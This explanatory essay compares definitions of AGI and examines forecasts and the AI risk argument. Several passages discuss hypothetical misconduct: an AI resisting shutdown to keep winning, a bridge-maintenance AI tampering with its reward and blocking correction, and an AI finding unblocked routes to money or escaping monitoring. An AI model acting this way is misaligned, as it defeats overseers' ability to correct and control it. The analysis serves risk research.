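Dividing by resources, like requiring ordinary starting means, helps stop an agent from looking clever just because it has more resources. But a more efficient agent can achieve less. An agent that exerts 10 bits of optimization with one unit of energy scores 10 bits per unit, while one that exerts 100 bits with 50 units scores only 2, although it hits a vastly smaller target.

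Yudkowsky and Soares now call one intelligence more general than another if it can predict and direct events in more kinds of environments and cope with more kinds of difficulty. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare people with falcons and sperm whales. A falcon would drown in the deep sea and a whale could not survive a fall from the sky, but people fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale in machines they designed. The comparison counts the tools people make as part of what people can do. The causal-reach definition does the same, provided that the agent starts without the tools.

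In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger defines his term *STEM-level AGI* as AI with the basic mental machinery for "par-human reasoning about all the hard sciences". He wanted a higher threshold than "AGI" because some definitions of AGI might already include GPT-4. Like many clever people, a STEM-level AGI could still be bad at physics because it had never studied the subject.

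Bensinger's definition is therefore two steps away from any effect on the world, since a system with the right machinery may lack the knowledge it needs, or have the knowledge but no laboratory. "Par-human" also leaves open which humans set the standard. Bensinger has since explained that he had in mind a scientist who makes original contributions, and that he wants to include the ability to run experiments and use physical tools. That addition brings the definition closer to causal reach, because a system needs tools to show that it can use them.

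*Transformative AI* is defined entirely by its effects. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, uses the term for AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he intended the term to be more inclusive than AGI or superintelligence. His longer definition covers surveillance systems and autonomous weapons if they become the main cause of such a change. A system could therefore be transformative without being general, and a general system might not be transformative if its owners never let anyone use it.

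The comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what change on that scale would consist of, even if AI outperformed people in many jobs or made major contributions to science. Open Philanthropy found that most people misunderstood the term, partly because they had often heard that AI would start a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Such effects also take time to appear, so an engineer looking at an early steam engine could only have predicted that steam power would transform Britain.

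### AI that could manage without people

One recent proposal defines AGI by both an ability and a result. According to the ChainCatcher news item *Vitalik*, Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defined AGI as AI powerful enough that, if it were put into robot bodies and all humans suddenly disappeared, it could continue civilization by itself. He conceded that this would be very difficult to measure.

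In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, prefers a milestone that she considers more concrete than AGI. She imagines a set of AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them. This AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died.

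Buterin's definition gives the AI robot bodies, so it is about ability, whereas Cotra's requires AI systems to already have enough robots and factories to survive. If everyone died while people still ran the power stations, an AI clever enough to run them might not be able to build the necessary robots before the electricity failed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the production of AI quickly once AI can do the work, an important point of disagreement with anyone who expects a long delay.

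In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty. He could accept that AI might have good enough brains within ten years, but he doubted that enough good bodies would exist by then. Robot hands are much clumsier than human ones, and a robot that breaks down every week can't replace a human body that works for decades. Cotra suspected that poor brains hold humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do.

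They also disagreed about how much workers' unwritten knowledge would hold AI back. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because many workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies would have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment.

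Lee and Cotra's disagreement shows how much a definition based on what an AI can do in the world depends on the means by which it acts. Lee thought an AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, if willing people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. But he thought it would need tens of millions of them, since somebody would have to be present at each mine and telephone pole for the small part of the work that machines can't do. Cotra found it plausible that thousands of people would be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

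Self-sufficiency alone can't define general intelligence, because bacteria have it. They have copied themselves without human help for billions of years. Self-sufficiency requires broad competence only for AI that runs on something like today's chips, whose manufacture involves mining, chemistry, optics, construction and power generation. An AI population running on simple machines that fed on sunlight and carbon might survive with very little competence.

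### Whether a general AI must be able to spread through space

Some participants in online debates about AI say a system isn't an AGI unless it could work out how to travel to other stars and use the materials there to copy itself. They assume that it starts with a physical *effector*, a device such as a robot arm that acts on matter. They argue that, given enough time and planning, it could use almost any effector to build better ones and so gain every other physical ability. They think ordinary people could send out the first starships within a few centuries, so they wouldn't consider an AI very general if it had an effector but could never do the same.

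Their opponents reply that people are the standard example of general intelligence and haven't yet spread beyond Earth. If the definition required this ability, we wouldn't know whether people were generally intelligent, and there would be no confirmed example of general intelligence. AGI may well be able to spread through space, but that should be established by argument rather than built into the definition. They also doubt that a ship full of people could rebuild industry on another planet. Industry on Earth came after millions of years of biological evolution and thousands of years of culture, in a biosphere that suited the people who built it.

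The opponents are right about the definition. If someone defines AGI as AI that can colonize the galaxy, their claim that AGI can do this only restates the definition. They still have to show that any particular system has this ability.

The theorem has some support. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", a capacity that makes other capacities easier to acquire. People evolved on the African savannah but settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and remote islands by inventing clothing, shelter, farming and navigation. However, this took many generations, and people could already breathe the air and eat some of what they found.

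"Almost any effector" is also too strong. Suppose a machine on an airless moon can make 99% of its own mass from local rock but needs chips from Earth for the rest. Making a million copies would require importing chips with the same total mass as 10,000 complete machines. The argument works only if the machine can eventually make the chips too, which may be the hardest parts to make and may require a different effector from the one it has.

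### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers distinguish between specific and general abilities, which helps with harder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), last revised in 2025, describes a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball. She has the *specific* ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. A similar player who is miles from a court and has no racquet lacks the specific ability but has the *general* ability, because she has the training and has served many times.

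A tennis player has a general ability to serve even when she is away from the court, and even if she can do nothing else, so "general" here doesn't refer to breadth. Some philosophers call an ability *global* if it holds across a wide range of circumstances. A player who can serve only on a windless day, on a perfect court and without distractions has a *local* ability. Similarly, an AI that can complete purchases only on one familiar website has a more local ability than one that can shop anywhere.

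An agent's *narrow* abilities depend only on what it is like inside, while its *wide* abilities also depend on its surroundings. If a company runs one copy of a model on an isolated computer and gives an identical copy a bank account and internet access, the copies have the same narrow abilities but very different wide ones. Causal reach is a wide ability, but requiring ordinary starting means makes it a rough measure of a narrow one, because every system then gets the same surroundings.

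Suppose a brilliant scientist who knows how to make a vaccine, build a radio and run a company is locked in a cell, where she can currently attain almost nothing beyond its walls. She still counts as general under the causal-reach definition, provided the bar is one that talented people can meet, because the definition concerns what she could attain from ordinary means, and imprisonment hasn't taken away her abilities. If the definition used her present reach instead, whether she was generally intelligent would depend on whether the door was locked.

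A capable AI with no outputs resembles the prisoner, but there are two complications. First, such an AI may be hard to build. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* points out that a system can steer the world without a conventional output channel, for instance if programmers use interpretability tools to read its internal workings. Whatever they read and act on is in effect an output. The system is unable to steer the world only if nobody reads anything from it and it cannot make use of its physical side effects, such as heat and radio noise.

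The second complication is that the AI may never have acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ability relates an agent to an action, so the power to speak French is an ability but the power to understand it isn't. Reconnecting an AI to a keyboard it once used is like handing the tennis player her racquet. Connecting an AI that never had any outputs may be more like handing a racquet to someone who has only watched tennis, because an AI that has learned only to understand may be unable to do much with a keyboard.

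A simple computer that launches missiles whenever a sensor reading passes 100 has an enormous opportunity but almost no ability. It could kill millions of people, but it doesn't meet the definition, both because missiles aren't ordinary means and because the computer can't do anything in another domain. If it had a laptop and £10,000 instead of missiles, it would achieve nothing. It probably has no abilities at all in the philosophers' sense, because only agents have those. It has a *disposition* to launch the missiles, as a glass has a disposition to break when struck.

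A virus is a more awkward case because it does start from modest means. From a single infected person, it can spread to every continent, close schools, bankrupt airlines and change the result of an election. These effects span many unrelated domains. But the virus can't choose to close the schools and spare the airlines, and it would do the same things whichever outcome somebody wanted. Philosophers distinguish a *simple* ability from an *intentional* one, which requires some control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had only the simple ability to roll it. The virus has at most a simple ability to close schools, so it fails the definition as long as "attain" requires finding a plan for the outcome.

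A large state meets every part of the definition except perhaps the starting means. Its government can build bridges, vaccinate children, fight wars and send probes to other planets, and it can choose among these projects, but it uses taxes, an army and millions of workers to do so. The state is a very general agent made of people if those workers count as part of it. If they are means that the agent uses, the agent is a small group of politicians, who would achieve much less with a laptop and £10,000.

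The definition doesn't specify what is part of the agent and what is only a means it uses, and this problem also arises for AI. If a company runs a million copies of a model, all the copies together could be one agent, or a single copy could be the agent and the rest its workforce. Whether the AI counts as AGI may depend on this choice, even if everyone agrees about what the copies can do together.

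| Case | Competence | Present opportunity | General by causal reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist in a cell | Broad | Almost none | Yes, if talented people can meet the bar |
| Capable AI with no outputs | Broad understanding, perhaps no practice in acting | None | Depends on how it would do once connected |
| Simple computer wired to missiles | One fixed response | Enormous | No |
| Virus | No planning | Wide | No |
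| Large state | Broad | Enormous | Depends on whether its workers are part of the agent |

### Defining AGI by its internal workings

The causal-reach definition and the tests based on human tasks both concern what a system can do, however it works. Some writers on AI would prefer to define AGI by its internal workings. They believe that people use something like a correct algorithm for general intelligence, and that other systems may only approximate it.

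They compare the approximation to a simple formula that imitates a more complicated function. For example, *x* − *x*³/6 is very close to the sine of *x* (in radians) when *x* is small. At *x* = 0.5 the formula gives 0.4792 and the true value is 0.4794, but at *x* = 5 it gives about −15.8 and the true value is about −0.96. An approximate AGI might similarly match a real one on familiar problems and fail badly on others. It might need far more computing power, excel in some fields and do worse than a toddler in others, or be unable to open up a new field without help. It might also follow a plan coherently for a thousand years but produce noise after a million.

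These writers reject definitions based on effects because unintelligent things can have huge effects. A big enough antimatter bomb could destroy civilization, and nobody would call it an AGI. They accept that an approximate AGI might also be able to kill everyone, so distinguishing it from an AGI may not reveal whether a system is dangerous. The distinction is useful for predicting what a system will do next. Theories about agents and experience with people are a good guide if the system reasons as people do, but they may be badly misleading if it only approximates that reasoning.

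One reply is that no single correct algorithm exists. There may be many ways of thinking, which differ in many respects, and "generality" may be a loose name for several of these respects together. Today's neural networks look messy enough to fit this picture. The no-free-lunch theorem, sometimes cited in support, has little bearing on a world as orderly as ours.

Another reply is that an approximation of the correct algorithm may be able to turn itself into that algorithm, or build it. A mathematician makes mistakes, but she can check her work. If each check independently catches 90% of the remaining errors, three checks leave one in a thousand of the original errors. The important distinction would then be whether a system's errors shrink as it works longer. This is a better distinction than the original, partly because people can test it without knowing the correct algorithm.

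A third reply is to define AGI by its effects again, this time counting any software that could cause human extinction even if people tried to prevent it. This definition fails for the reason the missile computer illustrated, since a flight-control program that steers a large asteroid into the Earth might meet it but be able to do nothing else. Killing everyone is also much easier than killing everyone and then surviving without them, which would require the breadth that Cotra describes.

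The internal definition may be right in principle, but nobody can currently apply it because nobody has described the algorithm it depends on. Success at a varied list of outcomes is also some evidence about an agent's internal workings. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that does well at enough different goals must contain a model of its environment.

### Testing for causal reach

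Causal reach is close to what worries people about AGI. Few of them would worry about an AI that was better than every human at vocabulary tests but had no way to affect anything. The definition also correctly excludes the missile computer, which is dangerous without being general, and it counts an AI's ability to act through people.

Testing it is much harder. Testers can't safely let an AI try to take control of a country's electricity grid to find out whether it could, and if the result would be an irreversible disaster, even one success is unacceptable. Testing for a safe outcome may still take many attempts. To be 95% confident that a system's chance of success is below 1%, testers would have to see it fail about 300 times in a row, since a system with exactly a 1% chance would do that about 5% of the time.

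Much of the difficulty lies in saying what it means to be able to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a popular analysis, that an agent can do whatever it would succeed at if it tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this idea to machine learning, where researchers had been measuring capabilities without examining the concept. People have seen a tennis player serve, so we believe she can. Nobody has seen an AI take over an electricity grid, so evidence that one could has to come from simulations, from separate steps of a takeover, or from safer tasks that seem to need similar skills.

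Safer tasks can still be informative. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models, Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of useful work that people could do and the model couldn't. She attributed such failures partly to weak on-the-job learning and long-term memory. Running a vending machine involves setting prices and dealing with suppliers and customers, so it tests reach as well as knowledge. But success would be weak evidence about whether an AI could attack the grid, because many people would resist such an attack, while few try to stop a vending machine from making a profit.

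*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping the term "AGI" in policy decisions and tracking three specific capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. It notes that an AI that can't fold clothes or drive cars, and so isn't an AGI, could still be a national security concern. Testers can measure these capabilities much more directly than causal reach, but the causal-reach definition also covers routes to harm that nobody thought to list.

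The definition also depends on what the AI has access to. The phrase "ordinary starting means" can't entirely remove this dependence, because what is ordinary changes. If a laboratory started to accept experiments by email from anyone with a credit card, an AI with a laptop and £10,000 could achieve outcomes in biology that it couldn't the day before, and it might pass the test without any change to its software. This is a defect for someone who wants to describe the AI itself, but a laboratory manager deciding whether to accept such orders would want to know about this kind of change.

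## How the definition changes the risk argument

People who argue that AGI is dangerous often use the term several times in one argument, and the argument works only if it means the same thing each time. A common version has four premises:

1. *Arrival*: people will build AGI soon.
2. *Goals*: it will pursue goals.
3. *Conflict*: its goals may conflict with ours.
4. *Control*: it could then gain control that people cannot take back.

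All four premises are about whatever systems count as AGI, so a new definition can change the case for each of them. In the table, "open" means the definition leaves the matter to evidence.

| Definition | Arrival | Goals | Conflict | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of topics, with no performance standard | Certain, since chatbots met it in 2023 | Open | Open | Very unlikely for the first systems to qualify |
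| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Open until somebody sets a pass mark | True by definition | Open | Open |
| Learning every human skill as efficiently as people | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A well-educated adult's mental abilities | Likely | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's Charter | Open | Mostly true by definition, because the systems are "highly autonomous" | Open | Open |
| Transformative AI | Open | Open | Open | Open |
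| Self-sufficient AI | Open | Open | Open | Open, but the AI could survive without people |
| Causal reach | Open | Nearly true by definition, because the system has to plan for outcomes | Open | Open, but more likely |
| Able to cause human extinction even if people resist | Open | Open | Open | True by definition |

Definitions of AGI that make its arrival more certain usually make it less likely to take control. The chatbots of 2023 met the loosest definition and did not take control of anything. If AGI instead means an AI that could wipe out humanity despite resistance, the control premise is true by definition, but the argument then depends almost entirely on whether anybody will build such an AI soon.

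None of these definitions specifies an AI's goals, so they don't settle whether those goals would conflict with ours. Even in Legg and Hutter's model, where every agent pursues reward, the environment determines what earns it.

### Mixing two definitions

Suppose someone considers two definitions of general AI. A good text assistant nearly meets the weak definition, while the strong one requires an AI to outperform experts at almost everything. For each definition, they estimate the chance that people will build such an AI within ten years, and the chance that the first one built would permanently escape human control. The chance of escape combines the premises about goals, conflict and control. All the numbers here are invented.

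| Definition | Chance that people build it | Chance that it escapes control, if they do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Strong | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weak for building, strong for escape | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The last figure is about ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make in an essay that cites a forecast of AGI within two years and later describes what a superintelligence could do. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by saying that real AGI is far off and that today's chatbots are harmless. They are in effect multiplying 0.10 by 0.05, which gives 0.005, about ten times too low.

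A person might reasonably worry about both kinds of AI, but the two correct risks add up to only 0.0975, about a fifth of the mixed figure.

The risk calculation can validly start from the weak AI if it includes the chance of getting the strong AI given the weak one. If every AI that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, that chance is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, and multiplying 0.95 by 0.105 by 0.50 gives 0.05 again. Someone who expects the weak AI to speed up AI research may put the chance at 0.5, which would raise the risk to about 0.24. That estimate may be sensible, but it depends on a claim about how AI research will go, which the mixed calculation leaves out.

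### Means and ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the meaning of "intelligence" similarly changes within the standard argument. Their version of the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any goal.

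Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use different senses of "intelligence". An AI would need *general* intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An agent with general intelligence could presumably reconsider the goal itself, as people do.

Müller and Cannon use board games as an example. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, so to become a threat it would have to step outside the "frame" of chess and reason about its opponents or its electricity supply. They regard the ability to change frames as a feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose one battle to win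 the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a system to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but they don't expect it to realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first realization but not the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system whose only goal is to win at Go has a reason to stay switched on, because that helps it win, but no reason to decide that Go is unimportant. It could understand the idea that other things matter more, but would have no reason to act on it. Similarly, an AI that wants only to make paperclips might consider switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems, but it would judge the switch by the number of paperclips that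 would result, and normally refuse. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does.

This reply is convincing for an agent that has one fixed goal and knows what it is, because such an agent can search much more widely for means without reconsidering its ends. But Häggström accepts that people often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and that this makes their goals easier for others to influence. Real AI systems may be like people in this respect. Häggström also leaves open whether objective moral truths exist and could change an AI's goals.

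Müller and Cannon are still right that an AI can't threaten the world by thinking only about a board game. Superhuman play at one game is therefore very weak evidence for the control premise, and their objection is a good reason to ask for evidence that a system can plan across domains. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do a great deal of damage if people designed or used it badly.

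*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes another switch, in the conflict premise. Writers defend the claim that an AI could in principle have any goal, then argue as if they had shown that a hostile goal was likely. A pack of cards could be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, but a new pack usually comes sorted because of how the factory makes it. Similarly, an AI's likely goals depend on how people train it, so the conflict premise needs evidence about training.

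### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. The easier one now refers to "weakly general AI", but its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same milestone AGI. It required a single system to do four things:

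- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of a prize called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". According to the copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the AI. It must also average at least 90% on exam questions from many fields, solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and assemble the model car.

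The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* doesn't require a robot but sets a much higher standard for office work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

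| Forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 2039 to 2065, if it happens before 2100 |

The middle half of the "weakly general" forecast began on 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Taken literally, this means forecasters saw about a one-in-four chance that a developer had already announced a qualifying system. This could be true because judges can decide later that an existing system met the criteria.

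The institute's median expert gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the forecast dates assume that it does. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is probably in the late 2050s. The institute's superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

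The two Metaculus questions are the best evidence of how much the definition matters, because people answered them on the same site at the same time. Their medians are a little over three years apart. The gap of about twenty years between the harder Metaculus question and the institute's experts has several other possible causes. Most of the institute's panel must agree that AGI exists, while a credible statement by a developer can settle the Metaculus question. Metaculus's volunteers may also be unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests. According to the same review, 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition in 2022 and gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

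The date of a forecast matters too. In June 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the first general system. By October, the first had moved forward by almost ten months and the second by more than two years, although the definitions had not changed.

Small differences in wording can change a forecast considerably. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) reports a survey of AI experts, published in 2017 and led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The experts gave a median chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on how they were asked, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the figures were 3% or 10%. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the answers should have been close. The survey is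 too old to be a good guide to when AGI will arrive, but it shows why it is risky to compare forecasts that merely sound alike. The forecasting company FutureSearch avoids some of this problem by comparing researchers who use similar definitions, under which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

Metaculus also forecasts the step that the mixed calculation left out. Its forecasters expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a middle range of about 8 to 117 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the "first general AI system". Medians don't strictly add up, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the order makes sense if many forecasters expect superhuman thinking before a robot that can build a model car.

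None of these dates is a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because it doesn't require an AI to pursue long projects or have new scientific ideas. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's predictions, made a similar point about the Turing test. An AI might become capable of taking over the world long before it could pass the test, and an AI that passed might have no goals of its own or be too weak to overpower anyone.

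A probability of disaster "given AGI" therefore has to be based on the same definition of AGI as the forecast of when it will arrive. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Combining that figure with a date for much weaker or stronger AI would repeat the mistake in the invented example.

### Carlsmith's alternative

One solution is to describe the dangerous systems without using the term AGI. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy, notes that people use "AGI" for human-level ability, for human-like *learning* ability, and sometimes just for "the big AI thing; *real* AI; the special sauce". He also thinks that the usual contrast with narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. His own argument is about systems with three properties:

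- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its models are good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and the physical world.

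Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks the same is probably true of self-driving cars. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because the model may not be using the plan to achieve anything. To be strategically aware, a system would need to predict roughly as accurately as a person could what would happen if, for example, it resisted a shutdown, and use that knowledge in its plans.

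He gives a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, on the assumption that the earlier claims are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
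| Some systems in use will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treats the numbers as very rough. They are useful here mainly because all six refer to the same kind of system, so a reader can see which claim most affects the result. Someone who expects APS systems much sooner can raise the 65% and keep the other five numbers, unless earlier arrival would also leave less time to make the systems safe.

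Carlsmith admits that "advanced capability" is still imprecise. Which tasks give someone power depends on the rest of society, so skill at hacking banks would give little power in a country that used only cash. He chose a fairly low threshold, which some systems might meet without being much of a threat. A higher threshold would exclude more of the harmless systems but might also exclude some dangerous ones. He doubts that any single threshold would separate the dangerous systems from the rest.

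His three properties also don't include connections to the outside world, so a system that can only answer questions can still be a planner in his sense. He considers what it could do with its answers later in the argument, when he discusses the circumstances in which people use it.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns parts of this argument into claims that are easier to test. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This is easier to test than strategic awareness, but it is a different ability, since a system might recognize that it was taking a test without knowing what it could do with a bank account.

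### Danger without a single general system

An AI may be able to do serious damage without being general. Carlsmith gives the examples of a system that copies itself onto computers it has hacked, one that designs a new virus, one that controls automated weapons, and one that manipulates people well enough to change an election. Each needs only one kind of advanced skill, though most also need something besides skill, such as a laboratory, weapons or an audience.

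Specialization can still make AI safer. An AI that is excellent at cancer research but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would be much less dangerous than one that excelled at all four, and might be about as useful for curing cancer. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many specialized services rather than one general agent with goals of its own. Together, these services would provide the benefits of general intelligence. If this happened, AGI in the sense of a single general system might never arrive, and the arrival premise would be false even if powerful AI were widespread.

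A collection of AI services can behave like one agent. Suppose one AI designs bridges, another orders materials, a third persuades planning committees and a fourth manages contractors. None of them could get a bridge built alone. A person who approves each step can stop the project at any point, but if software passes the work from one AI to the next, the collection may be able to plan and build a bridge without her. Anyone who tested each AI separately for generality would miss what they could do together. Carlsmith therefore allows an APS system to consist of many smaller systems, and notes that a well-coordinated set of specialists can act as a general agent.

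How far companies will rely on specialist AI systems is uncertain. Specialists can be better at their own jobs, just as the best cameras are better than the one in a phone. But most people still carry a phone because one device is more convenient than five, and a general assistant saves them from coordinating separate assistants for email, travel and research. Generality may also come first because of how developers build AI, even when customers want a specialist. Carlsmith points out that GPT-3 learned a fairly general ability from predicting text before its developers adapted it to particular jobs.

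### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumption

A risk argument can also treat the agent's options as a separate premise. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) does this for an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards people give it.

Suppose an AI maintains a bridge. Every evening an inspector types a score between 0 and 1 into a computer, which sends it to the AI as its reward. The designers want the AI to learn that good maintenance earns the reward, but the AI could also conclude that the reward is just the number the computer sends, whatever the state of the bridge. Both explanations fit the records equally well as long as the inspector is honest and the computer works.

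The AI could find out which explanation was right by changing the number. Suppose it considers the two equally likely, normally scores 0.8, and has 1,000 days left. If the condition of the bridge is what counts, the AI would lose at most 0.8 from a day of tampering. If the number is what counts, tampering could raise its score by 0.2 every day, or 200 in total. The expected gain is about 100, against an expected loss of at most 0.4. After a successful test, the AI would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting the number, and its interests would conflict with the inspector's.

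The AI can't run this test if it can only choose which bolts to tighten. It needs some output that affects the number, perhaps through the computer or the inspector. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume, roughly, that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that we can't rule out on theoretical grounds. They state this assumption openly, which is an improvement on arguments that leave it unstated. A reader can accept everything Cohen and colleagues say about rewards and still ask whether a particular system has a rich enough set of actions.

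The assumption also concerns only what the agent could reach, so the agent would still have to find the right output. The outputs are "rich enough" only if some of them lead to the outcome, however many there are. Whether any do depends on the people and equipment that receive them.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, along with their concerns about them. One is *myopia*, which means giving an agent goals that cover only the near future. If the bridge AI's only goal were a high score today, it would gain 0.2 or lose up to 0.8 by tampering. At even odds, its expected loss could be as much as 0.3, so it would have little reason to try. Myopia changes the agent's goal, so nobody has to foresee every way of altering the number.

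### Forbidden outputs and limited access

A general AI could have open-ended options and still depend on access to people and machines for its reach. If its options are open-ended, no list of forbidden outputs can be complete, so people most concerned about this will concentrate on the AI's goals or decide not to build it. Those who focus on its dependence on access will concentrate on passwords, networks and permissions, because limiting that access would lower the risk.

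The strongest argument for open-endedness is that an attacker needs only one route that the defenders missed. Suppose there are 500 ways for an AI to obtain money it shouldn't have, and the designers have a 99% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that they block all 500 is less than 1% (0.99^500). A more intelligent AI might also know of routes that the designers have never considered, such as Yudkowsky's example of using a circuit as a radio. Listing more routes to block helps, but nobody can check that the list is complete.

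The best argument for limiting an AI's access is that people don't need to list every way it could cause harm. In an example Carlsmith applies to AI, an employer pays a contractor for his work and keeps him away from the company's bank account. She doesn't have to list every way he could steal from her. A list of permitted outputs has a similar advantage. If an AI can send only five commands to a factory robot, its designers don't have to consider the millions of commands it can't send. They still have to work out what the five commands could cause, which is manageable if the robot is in a cage but very hard if one of the commands lets the AI write anything to a human reader.

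Access also affects whether an AI can learn by trial and error. Suppose the AI in the example with 500 routes can't tell which ones the designers missed, so each attempt has a 1% chance of working. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting somebody who shuts the AI down, it has about a 2% chance of succeeding before that happens. But if it can work out in advance which routes are open, there is a better than 99% chance that it will find one it can use. Monitoring therefore protects much better against an AI that has to experiment than against one that can plan correctly the first time.

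Carlsmith's main doubt about limiting access is similar. If the contractor were a better hacker, he might get into the bank account without the employer noticing. The controls have to improve as AI does, although people could use other AI systems to help with this. Companies also have a reason to grant access, since an assistant is more useful if it can read email and make payments. A company that kept its AI on an isolated computer might be safe but lose its customers to a rival that didn't.

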